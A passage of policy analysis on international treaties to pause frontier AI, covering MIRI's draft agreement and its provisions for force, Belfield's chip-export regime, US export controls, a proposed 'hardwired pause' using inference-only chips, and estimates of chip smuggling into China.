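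Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others to stop dangerous development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* says that no member has to enforce the ban on outsiders. A cautious government could therefore join without promising to take part in sanctions or an attack, as long as it did not obstruct them.

The rules on research are stricter. They restrict work on better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips and training spread across many small sites. An international body would decide which work to ban and which to monitor. Members may not assist banned research anywhere, whether by funding it, hosting it, teaching, publishing or supplying chips.

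This duty is meant to stop researchers and laboratories from moving abroad to escape a halt. MIRI wants people who leave for a country outside the treaty to know that they risk arrest, and would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries. It would also offer asylum to anyone who reports a secret project, and pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

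Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. Governments could track a group this small, but even a few dozen emigrants could make a difference to a non-party. Paying them to stay has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Criminal penalties would be harder to apply to someone who has already left, because a non-party could refuse to extradite them.

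### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" in danger, a condition common in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking machines, or make them permanently unusable. After that, members treat it like any other non-party and may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

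Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such demanding terms. Without these terms, a country could stay in the pause while it built up chips, then leave with enough to reach the frontier within months. Under the terms, a country that refused to surrender its chips would break the agreement while still a member, and the other members could treat it as a cheat.

The same rule could keep away the states that matter most. A middle-sized state with many chips can keep them if it stays out, but has to give them up if it joins and later withdraws. A treaty alone could not force the United States or China to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries that could seize them. Each option would also give a rival a lot of power over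 a country's economy.

### Article XII: from sanctions to force

Article XII allows members to take what it calls protective actions against any country, party or not, that is trying to build superintelligence. The procedure has five steps:

1. A member needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out such work or is about to.
2. Except in an emergency, members first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
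3. If these fail, a member may sabotage the project by cyber operations, seize its chips, or use its armed forces to disable or destroy hardware and facilities. MIRI's post puts cyber operations before seizure and destruction, but the article itself sets no order among them.
4. The member publicly explains what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.
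5. It stops once the agreement's officials certify that the work has ended, the target has given up or destroyed the chips, or the member itself decides that the danger has passed. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, reviews the action.

The first step is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A country that trained a model with a tenth of that would exceed the limit, even if it only wanted a chatbot in its own language. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the member planning it would be the first to judge whether it was.

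A member can act without a prior vote. The Executive Council may later find that the action was unnecessary or excessive, but it initially consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The parallel version on the book's website has a 15-member council, with ten elected seats, that decides by majority. That council would be a better check on the two powers, and they may like it less for that reason.

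Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action by another member. This could prevent a quarrel between the United States and China over an attack on a third state. It does not restrain the attacked country, or an ally that also stayed out of the treaty, because neither has made the promise.

Scher and colleagues state all this openly because they consider the threat essential to the agreement and want to prevent misunderstandings. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would be unlikely to defy a group of major powers that sincerely feared for their survival. It concedes that a government might take the risk if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The threat therefore has to deter governments that the safety argument has not persuaded.

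### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the idea of using force widely known in March 2023 with his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. The limit on computing power would fall as methods improved, and countries would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

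Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they refused to stop. He rejected this reading two days after the article appeared. He meant that allies should destroy a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

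He said so in advance to prevent a miscalculation. Russia might threaten nuclear retaliation for any strike and expect the allies to back down, while the allies were too afraid of the data centre to do so. Each side would be counting on the other to give way, which could lead to a nuclear war that neither wanted. A clear warning might persuade Russia not to build. But it works only if Russia believes it, and the allies would find it harder to back down after giving the warning if Russia built anyway.

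Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories. He called his proposal extraordinary and did not expect governments to adopt it. He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. It is a poor precedent for attacking a country outside a treaty, because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

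### What international law allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. MIRI's draft treaty can still commit its members to refuse chips to outsiders, because countries are largely free to choose what they export, subject to trade agreements they have signed. But the draft cannot give members any new right to attack. The UN Charter forbids using or threatening force against another state, and it takes precedence over any other treaty. An open warning of air strikes could therefore be unlawful even if no attack followed.

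One of the Charter's two exceptions to its ban on force is self-defence under Article 51, which MIRI's draft invokes. The article recognises a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments and lawyers extend this to an attack that is clearly about to happen. The traditional test for such cases requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". It comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837.

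A training run would be hard to fit into this test. The outsider may intend no attack on anyone, and the danger may come from a system that escapes its control. A government that relied on self-defence would need to show, at a minimum, that:

- the outsider's system would probably cause harm comparable to an armed attack, and the law could treat that harm as one;
- the harm was imminent, or this was the last real chance to prevent it;
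- offers, sanctions and other peaceful means had failed or would take too long;
- the force used was no greater than needed to remove the danger.

The first two points depend on predictions that experts disagree about, and a state that waited for certainty might wait too long. Some governments already accept the "last chance" reading of imminence, which would help supporters of a strike. But it would also help any country that wanted to attack a rival's AI industry for other reasons, and China could use it to justify attacking an American laboratory.

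The other exception is a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If the Council found a threat to international peace, it could order sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member, including countries that never joined the pause. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for protective actions, but it gives this power to the Council, not to individual states.

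A UN Security Council decision against an outsider needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. If the outsider is one of these five, it can block any measure against itself. Even if the United States and China agree to act against another country, Russia, France or Britain could still protect it. In a comparable case, the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier. The legal route is therefore most useful against the same weak or isolated states that economic pressure can reach.

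### Two treaties that put pressure on outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer combined trade limits on non-parties with extra time and money for developing countries. Members banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, exports to non-parties starting in 1993, and later imports of goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it followed the rules. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India held back until members set up a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

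Nobody can say exactly how much of this success came from the trade limits. The limits gave countries that exported refrigerators a strong reason to join, but chemical companies had also developed substitutes. A country that gives up training more capable AI has no substitute that offers the same economic or military advantage.

The protocol's members also considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI treaty would face a similar problem. Authorities could block a foreign chatbot, but they could hardly tell whether a foreign company had used a forbidden model to design a drug or write accounting software.

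The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 had more mixed results. It offers civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons, and has 191 parties. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined after receiving promises of security. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine makes such promises less attractive to a country deciding whether to give up a powerful technology.

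India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology coordinated their export limits. In 2008 they exempted India, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with it. An important outsider can thus hope that its penalties will end once the members want something else from it. North Korea withdrew from the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that severe sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

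| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | Open trade, extra time and money for poorer countries | Civilian nuclear technology | Supervised computing power and technical help |
| Penalty for staying out | No trade in the chemicals or in goods that contain them | Limits on nuclear supplies | No AI chips, bans on AI services, sanctions and possibly force |
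| Leaving | One year's notice, after at least four years | Three months' notice | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| Result | Every UN member joined | Four nuclear-armed states are outside | Not adopted |

The Montreal Protocol could tolerate a few late joiners because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was still useful with four nuclear-armed states outside it. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so a record like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would be a failure by its standard. That record is more encouraging for someone who mainly wants to gain time or limit the number of dangerous projects.

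### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a narrower treaty that relies on restricting chip exports and has no provision for force. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulations met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could regain access by changing its rules. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless international inspectors can monitor it.

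The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a shared register. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Each seller becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could, for example, reveal its approximate location by how long it takes to answer a signal, or stop working unless it regularly receives permission.
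4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part, including any that offer themselves as a "compute haven" for unregulated training.

Belfield's agreement would permit frontier training under supervision, so it is not itself a pause. Countries that wanted a pause could use the same system by making a halt to frontier training one of the standards. This would treat outsiders more mildly than MIRI's approach would, since it would affect fewer than one chip in 400,000 and leave the rest of their trade alone.

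It would also be weaker. Belfield expects smuggling attempts, more efficient training methods and domestically made chips. He also expects resentment in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. He thinks the International AI Agency would probably begin without China, though the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. But if China had to stop frontier training to get them, it could no longer use them for the purpose it values most.

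### When a superpower refuses

Neither proposal offers a way to deal with a superpower that stays out. MIRI's draft depends on both the United States and China taking part, and each can veto changes to it. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that control the supply of advanced chips. If the United States refused a pause, the other four could in principle withhold chipmaking machines, manufacturing and memory from American companies, but all of them rely on American military protection.

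Middle powers that tried would need a treaty that the absent superpower could not block. The majority voting in the parallel version of MIRI's draft would help, though the draft reserves five of the 15 council seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. The conditions for the treaty to take effect matter too. The Montreal Protocol took effect once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. But the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Neither has ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

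A pause treaty among middle powers could use a similar threshold, for instance by taking effect only when the main chip suppliers and several large markets for AI services had joined. No supplier would then have to confront Washington alone. The members could close their markets to AI models trained after a certain date, and lift the ban if the United States joined. American companies would lose foreign revenue, but they could keep training on the chips they already had, and the US government might value its lead in AI more than those sales. The coalition would have a better chance of bringing the United States in if Americans were already divided over a pause and the offer strengthened those who wanted one.

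## How chip export controls limit what an outsider can train

MIRI's and Belfield's treaties both rely on withholding chips from countries that stay out. Governments can attempt this because every advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies.

### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the rest. None of the four owns a factory that can make these chips, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

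TSMC prints circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that can print with it. One machine costs about $200 million, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI. Delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday on how a pause might work. ASML buys the machines' mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.

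The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step as well, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

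Memory and packaging are the best places to restrict AI without damaging the rest of the electronics industry. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four designers used about 90% of the world's supply of memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Limiting them would therefore affect little besides AI chips, unlike MIRI's rule on 28-nanometre chips.

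How quickly an export control works depends on where in the supply chain it applies. If ASML stops selling chipmaking machines to a country, factories there can keep using the ones they have. If Nvidia stops selling chips to the country, it will have a harder time equipping its next data centre, but its existing ones will keep running.

### How an American licence rule reaches goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence for which destinations. An Nvidia chip that travels from California to Shanghai is plainly an American export. But most Nvidia chips start their journey in Taiwan, and a Chinese company could order a chip of its own design from the same factory. Two rules extend American control to such goods:

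- Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.
- Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign product can need a licence even if it contains no American parts. It is enough that the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology.

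Suppose a Chinese company orders an AI chip from TSMC. To restrict the sale, BIS has to establish that the chip exceeds its performance limits, that the buyer or destination is restricted, and that American technology helped to make the chip. The last is rarely in doubt, because TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers use American software. If all three conditions are met, TSMC needs a US licence to ship the chip to China, even though it was made in Taiwan. TSMC complies because BIS can fine it or cut it off from the machines, spare parts and software that keep its factories running.

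BIS can also act without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter that privately tells it a product now needs a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, BIS restricted Anthropic's models this way in June 2026. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States because BIS can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. BIS can restrict people as well as goods. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved.

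The Netherlands requires its own permits for exports of ASML's EUV machines, and no EUV machine has ever gone to China. If the United States were the outsider, the only controls left would be the Dutch permits and similar controls in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, because the US government would almost certainly not enforce its foreign direct product rule against itself.

### How many chips a training run needs

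Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, the run takes:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

A run of this size is roughly at the current frontier. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Newer chips are faster than H100s, so the actual run may have been larger than this example.

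An export control can reduce the number of chips an outsider gets, or the speed of each chip. American rules restrict speed by limiting a chip's total processing performance, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explains. BIS calculates this score by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H100 scores about 15,800, and the main limit since 2023 has been 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the limits, and it scores about 2,400. An outsider would need about 670,000 H20s to finish the example run in 145 days, if it used them as efficiently as the example assumes.

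A ban on only the newest generation has a much smaller effect. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do the arithmetic for training just over twice as fast as the older H200, so a country that can buy only H200s needs just over twice as many. It also pays for more electricity and cabling, but a rich state can afford that.

### Why fewer chips are enough each year

The threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues give is close to another estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. A sixfold yearly fall is slightly faster than the top of that range.

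After three years at the threefold rate, the example run needs only 1/27 of the computation (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so about 3,700 chips can do in 145 days what takes 100,000 chips today. The table also shows how many chips an outsider would need for a run equivalent to ten times the example run.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Chips to match today's run after three years | Chips for a run worth ten times as much |
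|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Threefold | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 680 | 6,800 |
| Sixfold | 460 | 4,600 |

The difference between the rates matters a great deal for enforcing a halt, because 17,000 H100s would fill a large data centre, while 460 would fit into 58 ordinary AI servers.

An outsider with few chips may progress more slowly than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. But AI that can do research itself could speed up the search for better methods, and neither estimate includes this effect.

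Matching an old capability is also easier than passing the frontier. An outsider that wants to match GPT-6 Astra knows that such a model is possible and can copy from it. To go beyond it, the outsider needs more effective computing power and must also use some of its chips for experiments before the final training run. Chip controls can therefore stop an outsider from passing a frozen frontier for longer than they can stop it from catching up. This helps little if existing models are already dangerous, for instance because they can carry out cyberattacks.

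### American controls since October 2022

The Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, says the real cause was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, which quotes him, says many experts then expected larger training runs to keep producing better models. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* adds that officials had learned frontier AI would need ten times as much computing power within a year.

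The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise nearly as good for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS based the limit on processing performance, which covered both chips, and also stopped Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips through overseas affiliates. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

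In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. It largely exempted 18 close allies, limited how many chips most other countries could import, and kept the ban on China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also controlled the export of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

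The diffusion rule is the closest American precedent for limiting middle-sized states. But its basic limit allowed each country the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s until 2027, enough to complete the example run in about 290 days, and approved companies could import more. The rule would have concentrated the largest AI projects in the United States and allied countries without stopping anyone from training.

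The administration then changed its policy on individual chips several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, in July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The government considered these sales case by case. By late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

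Many Chinese companies had turned to renting chips in overseas data centres. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Washington announced in November that data centres would need an American licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. Bob Chen, an investor in Shanghai, said that this and the measures against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term.

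### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of three bills in the annual defence bill, as Maggie Eastland reports in Business Standard. House and Senate leaders had already agreed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
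- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply American controls abroad. Companies would also need permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned this outright.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of revealing their location or being counted.

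As of 4 December, the final text was unpublished and Congress had not passed the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for at least half a century, so the three measures are likely to become law. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, though Trump had not publicly supported the three bills.

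A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first chance to buy advanced chips. Congress changed its mind largely because of a scandal over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for export violations. Politicians of both parties cited the scandal when they called for the bills.

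### A control meant to last ten years

The H20 went from legal to restricted and back to legal in about three months. A pause might have to last ten years, and the United States will hold three presidential elections by the end of 2036. A law is harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule, but the AI Overwatch Act's ban is guaranteed for only 18 months. In that time, progress at the threefold yearly rate would reduce the number of chips needed in the example from 100,000 to about 19,000.

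Relaxing the controls even briefly can have lasting effects, because the buyer keeps the chips when sales stop. If an outsider bought 100,000 H200s in a few months of open trade, it could complete the example run every 145 days for as long as the chips worked, and its engineers would use them more efficiently each year.

Allies also have to believe that Washington will keep its own controls in place. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Dutch government would find it hard to defend giving up such sales for a decade if an American president could reopen the Chinese market to Nvidia as part of a trade deal. An outsider that expects the controls to be reversed has a reason to wait for that instead of agreeing to a pause.

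Officials must also keep fixing the rules. Three years after BIS acted against purchases through overseas affiliates, ChinaTalk described an emergency patch for another loophole involving overseas subsidiaries and said that a gap concerning chip factories remained wide open. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the controls apply to sales but include no check on where the chips end up.

### Preserving a lead and enforcing a halt

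American controls can work as intended even if China's AI keeps improving, as long as American AI improves at least as fast, so Washington can restrict the newest chips and still sell older ones. Brookings links the case for looser controls to the view that superintelligence is not close, which would make a few years' lead in chips matter less.

A halt requires much more, because old chips remain useful.

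| | To preserve a lead | To enforce a halt |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Restrict the best generation | Restrict every chip that is useful for large-scale training |
| Older chips and existing stocks | Mostly leave them alone | Find, register and monitor them |
| Allies and domestic companies | Let them buy freely | Apply the same limits to them |
| Limits over time | Can rise as the leader's chips improve | Must fall as training methods improve |

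Existing chips are a particular problem with middle-sized states. A state that owned 10,000 H100s on the day of the halt would need four years to complete the example run. If it waited three years while the computing power needed fell threefold a year, it could then match today's frontier in 54 days. Export controls would not prevent this, because the state would not need to buy any chips. The other countries would have to persuade it to accept monitoring or surrender the chips it has. In a small host country, by contrast, participating governments could order their own companies to stop.

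Several proposals therefore combine export controls with other measures. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips through tax and sales records, intelligence, unusual electricity use and whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding limits on companies' chip production and a worldwide register of the chips they sell.

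*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that governments could halt production completely, because so few factories are involved. It also argues that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, inspectors could also check that factories which stay open make only ordinary chips.

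A fixed limit on training would gradually lose its effect. At the threefold rate, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match the example run's capability after about 5.7 years, and at the sixfold rate after about 3.5 years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts test new models and meet regularly to lower the limit whenever a model has reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. Each reduction would bring smaller data centres under the rules.

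### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", a proposal to stop frontier training for perhaps ten years by changing the kind of chips the world produces. Two of the paper's co-authors, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen also wrote the newspaper article that Mint published in English.

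To train a model, chips must calculate how each of its internal numbers should change, store the new values and exchange a lot of data with one another. To answer a user's question, which is called inference, they only need to read the numbers. An inference-only chip does this efficiently but restricts the operations needed for training. One version has a single approved model built permanently into its circuits. Such chips exist, but few companies want them while a better model appears every few months. They would stay useful for years during a pause.

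The plan has three parts:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips.
2. Until enough of these are available, governments register the existing training chips and verify that nobody uses them for frontier training.
3. Owners gradually retire the old chips. Scientists could keep some in internationally governed centres for declared, open research.

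This approach would cost the AI industry less than a complete stop to chip production, because people could go on using existing AI and data centres could expand. Gan calculated that members would have less and less time to respond to a cheat as computing power grew during a pause, and this approach would also slow that decline.

The plan to stop factories from making training chips would limit a third state outside the pause more than an export control would. Under an export control, millions of these chips are still sold elsewhere, and a smuggler needs only a small fraction of them. If production stopped, the outsider could obtain only used chips, and the supply of those would shrink every year.

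### Objections to the hardwired pause

The plan depends on finding the chips that already exist. Fithian is optimistic because purchases of expensive equipment leave records. An American business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report them to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. But an outsider would not have to show its tax records to anyone. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause unless the count of chips is complete enough.

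Better training methods are a more serious problem over ten years. If the threefold rate continued, two H100s could match the example run in 145 days. Even at 1.8-fold, a few hundred would be enough. Progress would probably slow once the largest laboratories stopped, but a ten-year pause would still need to restrict research as well as chips. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that how long a pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

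The plan would also produce ever more chips for inference, and inference can partly replace training. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of inference. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* finds signs that limits based on training alone are becoming less reliable. Inference-only chips that run only approved models would reduce this danger, though existing models could still become more capable as users gave them more computing power.

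Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because much of its computing power goes into generating attempts at problems, which is inference. An outsider could try to generate these attempts on inference-only chips and keep its few training chips for updating the model. This would be hard if each inference chip had one model built into it, because the chip could not run the updated version. Chips that merely perform training operations slowly would be a weaker barrier.

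Nobody has yet proved on a large scale that a data centre of ordinary AI chips is doing only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes replacing the fast cables between server racks with ones thousands of times slower, which could still carry text but would hamper training. Fithian says verification tools are still in development, but argues they need not be perfect, because hiding 100,000 chips for months is much harder than hiding a few. His argument weakens as better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide.

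The companies that own today's best models would gain too, since no competitor could train a better one. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. That might make a pause more attractive to OpenAI and Anthropic and less attractive to countries without a frontier developer, which would have to rent or buy foreign AI for ten years.

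Amodei opposes any complete halt, and on 30 November he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed developers could make it safe. Lifland's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, and try to slow China down.

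The hardwired pause includes no plan for a China that refuses. Holliday says the working paper studies only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and can verify that the other is doing so. If China stayed out, it would keep making its own training chips while the factories that supply the United States switched to inference-only chips, so the hardware advantage that gives Washington time to pause would shrink. If the United States stayed out, it would start with the world's largest stock of training chips. Fithian thinks other countries could slow either superpower considerably by withholding parts of the supply chain, but that forcing one to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree.

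## Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

If China stayed out of a pause, its developers could get around chip controls by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres or buying Chinese-made ones. Each route needs its own countermeasure, and closing one can push developers towards the others.

Analysts compare the routes in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines these as the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it overstates how useful most Chinese chips are for training.

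ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), more than an eighth of the world's total. They rent about 1.03 million abroad, bought 904,000 from domestic makers, and got 460,000 through legal imports and 452,000 through smuggling. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also comes to about 2.8 million. Its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

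### How many chips smugglers bring in

A smuggler needs a company that can legally buy Nvidia chips, often one in Southeast Asia. The company orders servers as if for its own data centre, and brokers send them on to China. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States restricts, so dealers there advertise them. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 offers. These offers implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

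Chip smuggling into China grew quickly. CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to bring in hundreds of chips that year, or at most a few thousand. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen said industry sources had told him of large-scale H100 smuggling by early 2024. CNAS's central estimate for all of 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 159,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Epoch reached the total in two ways and then combined them:

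- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say someone diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for smuggling that nobody noticed. This gave 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a dealer. This gave 700,000.

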